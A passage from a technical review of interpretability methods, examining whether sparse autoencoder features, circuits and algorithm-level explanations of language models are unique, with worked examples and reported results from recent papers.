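This shows that the mechanism can produce such instability, but not that it explains all the instability in GPT-2. The unstable features in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The unstable features were therefore much less constrained than they would be in a plane in 32 dimensions.

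### Larger dictionaries

The researcher must also choose the number of features in the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a larger dictionary simply adds features to those of a smaller one. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it got worse, the feature mostly duplicated something already there.

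Larger SAEs contained both kinds. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE had noticeably larger errors on text where this feature was active. The smaller SAEs are therefore incomplete.

Larger dictionaries have a different problem because they can combine several features into one. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one, so a preference for sparsity favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square". To see if this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary of a first one, which had 49,152 features. The second SAE rebuilt each feature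 from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features including science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with E. These basic features resembled the ones in small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2.

On average, this decomposition explained 55% of the variance of the original features. That is substantial for so few components, but the unexplained variance may include something specific to Einstein that the basic features miss.

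Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is one correct list of features. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of features from a well-behaved dictionary, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that no other exact dictionary can use fewer features per activation, and that any exact dictionary containing fewer features in total must use at least twice as many for some activations. Under further assumptions, as SAEs grow, they should recover more of the true features, starting with the most common.

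Their experiments fit this prediction fairly well. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, again with a similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while the figure for principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity, was at most 15%. In medium-sized SAEs, narrower features replaced some broad ones, which returned in larger SAEs.

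These results are compatible with what Leask and colleagues found about incompleteness, but less compatible with what they found about composite features. Peng and colleagues expect composite features to break up as dictionaries grow. The number of active features may explain part of the difference. It stayed between 35 and 44 across all sizes of the GPT-2 SAEs, while Peng and colleagues raised it from 32 to 128 as the dictionary grew. When they also allowed more active features in the smaller SAEs, the temporary loss of broad features went away. The models also differ. Features that persist across sizes don't prove the assumption that a true dictionary exists.

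### Same dictionary, different codes

Even if every run found the same dictionary, two SAEs could explain the same activation differently. With the three atoms above, one encoder might describe (2, 1) as 2*e*₁ + *e*₂ and the other as *e*₁ + √2 × *d*. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, given any encoder that uses all the features, there is another that is equally accurate but activates different features on some inputs. Their construction puts two pairs of atoms in one plane, and either pair can describe every vector in that plane.

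They therefore call an SAE identifiable only if independent runs agree on both the dictionary and the codes, up to the order and sign of the features. To get there they use the restricted isometry property, which requires that

(1 − δ)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*z*‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code *z*. If *z* is the difference between two codes, the left-hand side means that the vectors they produce differ by at least √(1 − δ) times as much as the codes do. The spark condition only ensures that different codes never give exactly the same vector. Restricted isometry with δ below 1 also prevents very different codes from giving nearly the same vector, so it covers stability as well as uniqueness.

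In the example, δ = 0.71 is enough for any two of the three atoms, so if two one-atom codes differ by 1, their vectors differ by at least 0.54. No δ below 1 works when all three atoms are active, because *e*₁ + *e*₂ − √2 × *d* is zero.

Checking the condition for a real dictionary is infeasible, since there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 features out of 4,096. Nelson and colleagues replace it with an approximate version that covers only the features active on pairs of inputs that actually occur. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy this version, reconstruct the activations well and have sufficiently varied codes, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree. The difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. This guarantee covers only inputs like those in the training data. While checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, they found and fixed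 an assumption that was too weak.

Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) changes the TopK design in up to three ways. It allows negative entries in the code, so the dictionary doesn't need separate features for opposite directions. It also penalizes violations of the approximate condition. One version has an encoder that refines the code in five steps. The table shows how well pairs of runs agreed as the researchers added each change in turn. The last column is the number of features active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one.

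| Data | Design | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic | Negative entries allowed | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic | With penalty (iSAE) | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic | With five-step encoder | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-160M | Negative entries allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
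| Pythia-160M | With penalty (iSAE) | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-160M | With five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The synthetic results are nearly perfect, but the researchers generated the data from codes with both positive and negative entries, which suits their design. On Pythia-160M, two TopK runs had similar dictionaries but shared only about 23 of the 40 features active on a typical input. Allowing negative entries raised this to about 31. The penalty, the part most closely tied to the theorem, lowered it to about 28 on Pythia but increased the overlap on DINOv2, an image model. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction of both models but the least agreement on active features. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. The theorem doesn't address this problem because it is about well-trained SAEs.

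Other designs make different compromises. Wang and colleagues train SAEs to list features in a fixed order, with the most important first. On the language model Gemma-2 2B, the order became more consistent, but the features agreed less on average than in a related design. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had more stable features, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

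### Agreement is not the same as truth

If two runs disagree, at least one of them has missed something or made an arbitrary choice. Agreement between runs is some evidence that they have found the network's real features, but it isn't proof. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features almost vanished. But experiments on synthetic data, where researchers know the true features, show that runs can agree without recovering those features and can recover true features without agreeing.

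Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data generated from 80. The best matches to the 80 true features had an average similarity of 0.95, but the agreement between two runs was only 0.77. The first figure uses 80 features from each SAE, while the second uses all 160, so surplus features can lower the agreement even if both runs recovered all 80 true features.

In a synthetic test by Wang and colleagues, however, ordinary SAEs were more similar to each other (0.57) than to the true dictionary (0.48). Song and colleagues had suggested that agreement between runs can serve as a practical lower bound on recovery, but in this test it overestimated recovery, as one would expect if the runs share some of their mistakes.

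A shared preference for sparsity could have this effect. In the example with colours and shapes, every run with room for nine features might find the same nine combinations, even if the network represented colour and shape separately. Training more runs would not expose the problem, but leaving all blue squares out of the SAE's training data might. If the network's activation for a blue square is the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction, the six-feature dictionary can describe it with two features, whereas the dictionary of combinations has no single feature for it.

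## Is there one circuit behind a behaviour?

Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task, as if a network had only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) collected examples of this wording in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, but knew of no work on circuits that stated the assumption of uniqueness. Different searches often return different circuits. This may be because the searches are unreliable, because several circuits score equally well, or because the network actually does the same task in several ways.

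### How researchers find and score circuits

To search a language model for circuits, researchers usually treat its attention heads and MLPs as nodes in a graph, with an edge wherever one component's output can feed into another. A circuit is a subset of these edges. The best-known algorithm, ACDC, tests the edges one at a time and drops each one whose removal changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. Other methods attach an adjustable switch to every edge and train all the switches together to preserve the behaviour with few edges.

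A dropped edge still has to carry some value. Researchers set it to zero, to an average, or to its value on a corrupted prompt that lacks the information needed for the task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use four standard scores:

- Faithfulness is the average distance between the output probabilities of the circuit and those of the full network.
- Sufficiency is how often the circuit answers correctly when all other edges are dropped.
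- Necessity is how often the network still answers correctly without the circuit's edges. A low figure means that the circuit is necessary.
- Minimality is the share of all edges that belong to the circuit.

### Two paths for one signal

These scores conflict in the two-node network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Nodes A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If half of all inputs are 1 and dropping a node means setting its value to 0, the possible circuits score as follows.

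| Circuit | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of the rest | Share of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| A | 100% | 100% | 1/2 |
| B | 100% | 100% | 1/2 |
| A and B | 100% | 50% | 1 |

Suppose either of two nodes, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour. Removing only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one node at a time might conclude that neither matters. A search like ACDC drops whichever node it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the circuit it finds depends on the order of testing. A minimal circuit includes only one of the two nodes, but by the necessity score only the pair is necessary.

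Forcing one node to 1 while the input is 0 breaks the tie in favour of the pair. If a quarter of the queries force A to 1, for example, the circuit with B alone gets half of those wrong, so its risk is at least 1/8. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a general rule for cases where some allowed explanation answers every query perfectly. Adding queries can only shrink the set of perfect explanations, so a researcher can't make a circuit unique by removing queries.

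Backup behaviour looks similar but works differently. Suppose B copies the input only when A is 0. Normally A alone determines the output and B stays at 0, but if a researcher removes A, B takes over and the output doesn't change. All the scores in the table stay the same, although only one path is now active in normal operation. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at B while the network runs undisturbed.

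Something like this happens in real models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that some attention heads in GPT-2 stay largely inactive until someone disables the heads that normally supply a name. Other researchers described a "hydra effect", in which components compensate for the loss of an important head or layer. A small drop in performance after an ablation can therefore understate what a component normally does.

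### Counting every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues avoided unreliable searches by choosing a network small enough to check every circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and measured the circuit error, the share of inputs on which its answer differed from the full network's. They found 85 circuits with an error of zero.

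They then looked for readings of each circuit. A reading assigns every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that is consistent with its activations. On average, each of the 85 circuits had 535.8 readings. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if everything above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 1.5. Either gate can be part of a reading if the later neurons can be assigned gates consistent with it.

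Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could represent the algorithms' intermediate steps. They scored each match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is how often the network responds as the algorithm predicts when a researcher swaps internal values between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, at least one for each algorithm. Together, the two approaches gave 45,702 explanations of one tiny network.

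The count of 45,702 overstates the number of separate mechanisms, because adding a harmless neuron to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, and the search counted both. Some interpretations of a circuit also differ only in situations that never arise. In one circuit from a similar network, the output neuron could be computing either "not its first input" or "its second input but not its first". These interpretations disagree only when both of the neuron's inputs are 0, which never happens on the four possible inputs to XOR. This is underspecification, and forcing both of the neuron's inputs to 0 could resolve it. Two perfect circuits that run through different neurons are a better sign of overdetermination.

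### What makes a circuit more or less unique?

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Méloux and colleagues trained many more networks on various logic gates, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The true numbers of circuit readings are higher, because this search covered only circuits that left out at least about 30% of the network.

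Training one network on several gates at once lowered the counts, as one would expect if the tasks compete for the same neurons. The effect was significant for up to four gates but not for more.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) examines the conditions more closely, also in small networks trained on logic tasks. Networks with wider hidden layers again had significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness, while task complexity was a strong predictor. Simpler tasks left networks with one causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits. One pathway can have many circuits if a circuit may include parts that make no difference.

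Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, to see whether the problem disappears with more realistic data. They could not check every circuit in it, so they searched only its last layers, which again had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the full network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. The researchers made the last layers narrow so that they could search them, so the result is weak evidence of how many circuits to expect in a network without such layers.

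### Why sparsity doesn't settle it

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. A difference of one node is weak evidence about what the network does, because training isn't guaranteed to produce the smallest possible mechanism.

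A researcher who accepts the smallest circuit still has to interpret it. In a second XOR network, one of the 12 sparsest circuits could be interpreted in 24 ways.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Researchers can't search language models exhaustively, but they can look for counterexamples. Chen and colleagues used a standard test in which a model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John were in the shop, and John gave a drink to". A circuit passes if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", so guessing scores 50%. The researchers trained switches on the edges of GPT-2 to find one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

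The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each answered every example correctly with all other edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two sets of these sizes drawn at random from GPT-2's 32,491 edges would share only about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits with accuracies between 91% and 100% overlapped by 5% to 11%.

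Chen and colleagues then collected 20 circuits for the sentence task. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. They conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core. But the circuits do share a small, important core, because 20 random sets of the same size would almost never have an edge in common, and the 11 edges alone scored over 90%.

Three of the 11 edges form a chain from the input, through one MLP and one attention head, to the output. This chain alone scored 86.7%. Removing any one of its edges from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit that scored above 80%.

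They did find good circuits without these edges after splitting the task into sentences that mention the recipient first and sentences that mention the giver first. They take this as evidence that no part is essential. But the split makes the task easier. If the recipient always comes first, a circuit can succeed by picking the first name, a strategy that would fail on the full task. The new circuits may therefore be solving a different problem.

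Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are not backups because all of them are present and active during normal operation. The circuits' scores alone can't establish this, because each circuit was tested with the rest of the network set to zero. A spare path can get a perfect score in that test, as the example with A and B shows.

### Why there are so many candidates

Chen and colleagues also prove that several circuits with little overlap must exist if the contributions of edges approximately add up and the correct answer wins by some margin. The number of possible circuits then grows so fast that different ones must produce nearly the same total.

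A simplified calculation shows why. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 edges out of 40. If each edge changes the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John" by at most 1, the total for 20 edges lies between −20 and 20. That range contains 40,000 intervals of width 0.001, so on average more than three million choices fall into each interval. If the test only checks which name scores higher, every choice in an interval well above zero passes.

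A more demanding test should leave fewer candidate circuits, and it did in experiments by Chen and colleagues. Using another search method, they first required circuits only to choose the right name. Circuits from different runs shared 35 of the 644 edges that appeared in any of them. When the circuits had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word, they shared 226 of 787. Chen and colleagues suggest that the greater overlap comes from preserving outputs that are irrelevant to the task. They may be right, but that would also mean that much of the non-uniqueness comes from testing circuits on only two words.

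ACDC gave different circuits even though it is designed to match all of these probabilities. When only the order in which it tested attention heads within each layer changed, the circuits shared 174 edges out of 608. Head numbering is arbitrary, so this variation comes from the search, which has to select among edges that can substitute for each other.

### Every subset of 12 neurons

In an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group of neurons is necessary. He could not run Qwen3-32B, so he selected groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

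The questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", required two steps. The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz copied the activations of the 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. In most cases, "Simba" then scored higher than "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

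| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Smallest subset that did so | Of these questions, how many had two separate subsets that each did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident, measured by the correct answer's lead over the alternative. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data, and the questions differ in other ways, so the link is tentative.

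Simple arithmetic would produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.6. If the lead is 3, any six neurons are enough to change the answer, and so are the other six. If the lead is 5, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must share at least six. So the size of the lead can determine whether separate subsets exist, even when each neuron contributes the same amount.

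The measured effects were mostly additive, though groups of neurons had somewhat less effect than the sum of their neurons' separate effects. The separate subsets in this study are therefore weaker evidence of redundancy than A and B in the small network, where the second node adds nothing once the first is active. Still, they show that a demonstration with 12 neurons doesn't establish that all 12 are needed to change the model's answer.

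Yavuz also found a group of neurons that passed the usual checks but showed no sign of carrying information about the question. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result was similar on rephrased and new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly constant. The model depended on this constant signal, but nothing suggested that it indicated which city was correct. A researcher who only zeroed the neurons and compared them with random ones could easily have missed this.

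### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The rule is the same for common and rare words. They divided words into four frequency bands, added a mixed control condition, and ran ACDC on three fresh sets of examples for each of the five conditions. Repeating this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters gave 75 circuits.

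Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in four of the models the circuits for rare words were larger. To test whether these differences meant that the models process rare words in their own way, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those that ACDC had selected for only one. The added edges improved performance on other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own, which suggests that they were not very specialised.

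As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules. A cue at the start indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or give a memorised answer. In six models, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying and disabling MLPs damaged only the memorised answers, which confirmed that the rules used different components. The same method clearly detected this difference.

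| Task | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Benefit of condition-specific edges elsewhere, relative to their own condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying common or rare words | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.37 to 0.76 | 81% to 97% |
| Copying or recalling, depending on the cue | 0.79 | 0.21 | About −6% |

The control makes it less likely that the method missed specialised mechanisms for rare words, although small purpose-built models are easier cases than pretrained ones. A smaller experiment on noun-verb agreement gave broadly similar results.

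### Is there a common core?

The edges common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest Pythia model but 14% in the largest. Adding the edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuits in every model except the smallest, where the estimate was too unstable to use. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit may therefore explain part of the contrast with Chen and colleagues, who looked for edges present in all 20 circuits. An edge that each search has a 90% chance of finding has a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 independent searches. Chen and colleagues also penalised reuse, and their main tests set dropped edges to zero, while Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly replaced them with values from corrupted prompts.

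Estimates of the core also depend on what counts as keeping a component. If a circuit includes an edge from one attention head to another, many studies keep everything the first head sends, even to components outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the strict core's accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher under this looser test, which can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

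In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three searches on the same band, but the circuits worked equally well on each other's test examples. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search is unstable and that several circuits fit equally well. It is harder to establish whether the model also contains several independent pathways, because interchangeable circuits could be different samples of one redundant mechanism. The researchers suggest that selectively disabling several circuits could provide evidence of whether the pathways are independent.

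Their tests also can't rule out finer differences. ACDC keeps or drops each edge for the whole prompt, so it can't show whether two conditions use the same edge at different words. Shared components also don't guarantee a shared computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study of the sentence task with two names in which the same attention head carried different internal signals depending on the prompt's wording.

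## Does a network implement one particular algorithm?

A circuit shows which components matter but not what they compute. To claim that a network follows a particular algorithm, a researcher has to match the algorithm's intermediate steps to something inside the network. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a match is correct. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

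### Testing an algorithm

Consider a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. For AA BB and AB CD the answer is yes, and for AA BC it is no. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

- *L* is 1 if the left pair is equal and 0 otherwise.
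- *R* is 1 if the right pair is equal and 0 otherwise.

The answer is yes if *L* = *R*. Another algorithm might give the same answers without computing *R*, so correct answers alone don't show which algorithm a network uses.

An interchange intervention tests the intermediate steps. The researcher picks a base input, such as AA BC, and a source input, such as AB CC. The algorithm outputs "no" for both. But if it runs on the base with *L* taken from the source, *L* and *R* are both 0 and the output becomes "yes". The researcher does the same to the network, copying the activations that supposedly store *L* from the source run into the base run. The IIA is the share of these swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's, and guessing scores about 50% here.

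In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a hand-built network whose neurons match the algorithm directly. Two neurons compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Both are zero exactly when the left pair is equal, so copying their values from a run on another input also copies that input's value of *L*.

Trained networks are rarely so tidy. Suppose a layer stores *p* = *L* + *R* and *q* = *L* − *R*. Neither neuron holds *L*, but

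*L* = (*p* + *q*)/2 and *R* = (*p* − *q*)/2.

These formulas are an alignment map. For the base AA BC, *p* and *q* are both 1, which the map converts to *L* = 1 and *R* = 0. The researcher replaces *L* with the source's 0, converts back to *p* = 0 and *q* = 0, and lets the network continue with those values. The map has to be invertible so that the researcher can convert back.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) leaves the network unchanged and trains such a map until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the two-pairs task, researchers could not match the algorithm to sets of neurons, but succeeded after rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer.

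Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR network that even a perfect score doesn't make the match between network and algorithm unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that several alignment maps can exist for the same network and algorithm.

### When the map does the work

A flexible map can even make a network appear to take steps that it doesn't take. Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit that stores *L* and the finished answer *A* (1 for yes, 0 for no), but not *R*. The circuit outputs a copy of *A* and never uses *L*.

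A researcher can still recover *R* with the rule "*R* is 1 if *L* equals *A*, and 0 otherwise". For the base AA BC, the circuit stores *L* = 1 and *A* = 0, so the rule gives *R* = 0. Replacing *L* with 0 makes *L* and *R* equal. When the map converts these values back, the rule requires *A* = 1, so the circuit outputs yes. Every other swap works too, so IIA is 100%. But the last step of the algorithm, comparing *L* with *R*, happens in the map rather than in the circuit.

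Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something like this is always possible if there is no limit on the map. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
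- At every layer, each possible output can result from some set of activations.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The two-pairs task shows how the proof works. If each object is 0 or 1, there are 16 inputs, and by the second assumption each produces different activations. The map can describe these activations with three coordinates, one for *L*, one for *R* and a spare, each containing the number of the input, so input 5 becomes (5, 5, 5). The first coordinate determines *L* because it identifies the input.

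Copying the first coordinate from input 12 gives (12, 5, 5). No real input has this code, so the map can convert it back into any activations not yet in use. The researcher chooses activations for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give with *L* from input 12 and *R* from input 5. The third assumption ensures that they exist. Of the 16³ = 4,096 codes, 16 belong to real inputs, and the researcher can handle the other 4,080 in the same way. The map is a lookup table, so the network only has to keep the inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer.

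The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, ignoring rounding errors, a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random weights almost surely satisfies the second. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce practically every output.

### Matching algorithms to random networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, from rotations to invertible neural networks with several layers.

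They first tested a small network that did the two-pairs task with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm with *L* and *R* fell substantially in the third layer, which a researcher might take as a sign that the network no longer stores these variables there. But with a non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps achieved IIA above 80% even on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

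One algorithm's IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. This algorithm carries the first object along unchanged and does all the comparisons at the end. The researchers suspect that their non-linear map was too small, because the network's activations seemed to contain the first object.

The second experiment used the sentence task in which a model has to name the person who receives something. The algorithm's one intermediate variable is the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones ever learn the task. With non-linear maps, IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so the success must come from the map, which the researchers had trained to produce the algorithm's answers.

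The complexity of the map was more informative than the score. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training advanced. A linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Training therefore seems to make the variable easier to extract, which the eight-layer map alone would not have shown.

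But nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers had the same unresolved debate about probes, since a powerful enough probe can compute a property that the network itself doesn't.

### Does every system compute everything?

Philosophers met a version of this problem long before neural networks became widespread. On a simple view, a physical system implements a computation if one can map its successive states to those of the computation. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this view makes implementation trivial. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states, and one can label them with the steps of almost any program.

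David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also respect the system's parts and the causal relations among them. A labelled rock fails this test, because changing one part of it would not have the effects the program requires. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because the maps it constructs do respect causal relations, in that every swap has exactly the predicted effect.

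They accept the conclusion. In their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed maps, and if all maps are allowed, it implements every algorithm that fits. They argue that this is harmless because a true claim about implementation need not be a good explanation. A lookup table would be enough to control one fixed network on a fixed list of inputs, but people usually also want to predict what the network will do on new inputs.

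For example, suppose a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child compares *L* with *R*, we can predict success with arrows too, provided that the child can tell equal arrows from unequal ones. A child who relied on a lookup table would have no entry for arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a language model would handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison in another currency.

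An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this defence. When they trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, IIA was low. However, their maps worked on new examples built from familiar names, so testing only on such examples would not have exposed the problem. The defence also doesn't make the algorithm unique, since two algorithms could predict new behaviour equally well. Geiger and colleagues themselves expect the right class of maps to differ between systems and tasks.

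### Why researchers restrict maps to linear ones

Most researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps, usually rotations. This restriction rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information in directions or in subspaces spanned by a few directions.

The circuit that stores *L* and *A* shows why the restriction helps. A linear map cannot carry out the comparison for the circuit. Suppose the circuit outputs yes whenever *A* is above 0.5. With a linear map, the value of *A* after swapping *L* is the sum of a contribution from the source and one from the base. Write *s*₁ and *s*₀ for the contributions of two sources with *L* = 1 and *L* = 0, and *b*₁ and *b*₀ for those of two bases with *R* = 1 and *R* = 0. The algorithm requires *s*₁ + *b*₁ and *s*₀ + *b*₀ to be above 0.5, and *s*₁ + *b*₀ and *s*₀ + *b*₁ not to be. The first pair of sums would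 then total more than 1 and the second pair at most 1, but the two totals are equal, so at least one of the four swaps gives the wrong answer. If all four are equally common, IIA is at most 75%.

A rotation of 16 neurons also cannot act as a large lookup table, because it has 120 adjustable numbers, however many inputs there are, and applies the same rule to all activations.

Whether networks store their variables linearly is a separate question. One reason to expect this is that each neuron starts by computing a weighted sum, so later layers can easily read information stored along a direction. Geiger and colleagues list successful linear analyses of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax, and knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But these studies mostly looked for linear structure, so they were unlikely to find anything else. *Arithmetic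 in the Wild* (2026), which examines how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, describes three ways of finding features, and all three still produce linear ones.

Counterexamples also exist outside large language models. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store each symbol as a direction and its position as the length of the vector along that direction. If two positions contain the same symbol, their vectors lie on the same line, so no linear map separates them.

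In Sutter and colleagues' sentence experiment, the linear map's score followed the model's accuracy. They find it intuitive that this favours the linear hypothesis, but they could not justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Copying activations along a single direction can mislead as well, according to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their smallest example is a network that returns its input *x*. Its three hidden neurons hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and

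output = 0 × (first neuron) + 2 × (second neuron) + 1 × (third neuron).

The signal travels through the third neuron. The first has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero in normal operation.

We can now run the network on 1 but replace the sum of the first two neurons with their sum from a run on 5. The sum changes from 1 to 5 while their difference stays at 1, so they become 3 and 2. The hidden layer is then (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction appears to store the input, although the third neuron never changed. The information came from the first neuron, but it affected the output through the second, which is normally dormant. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

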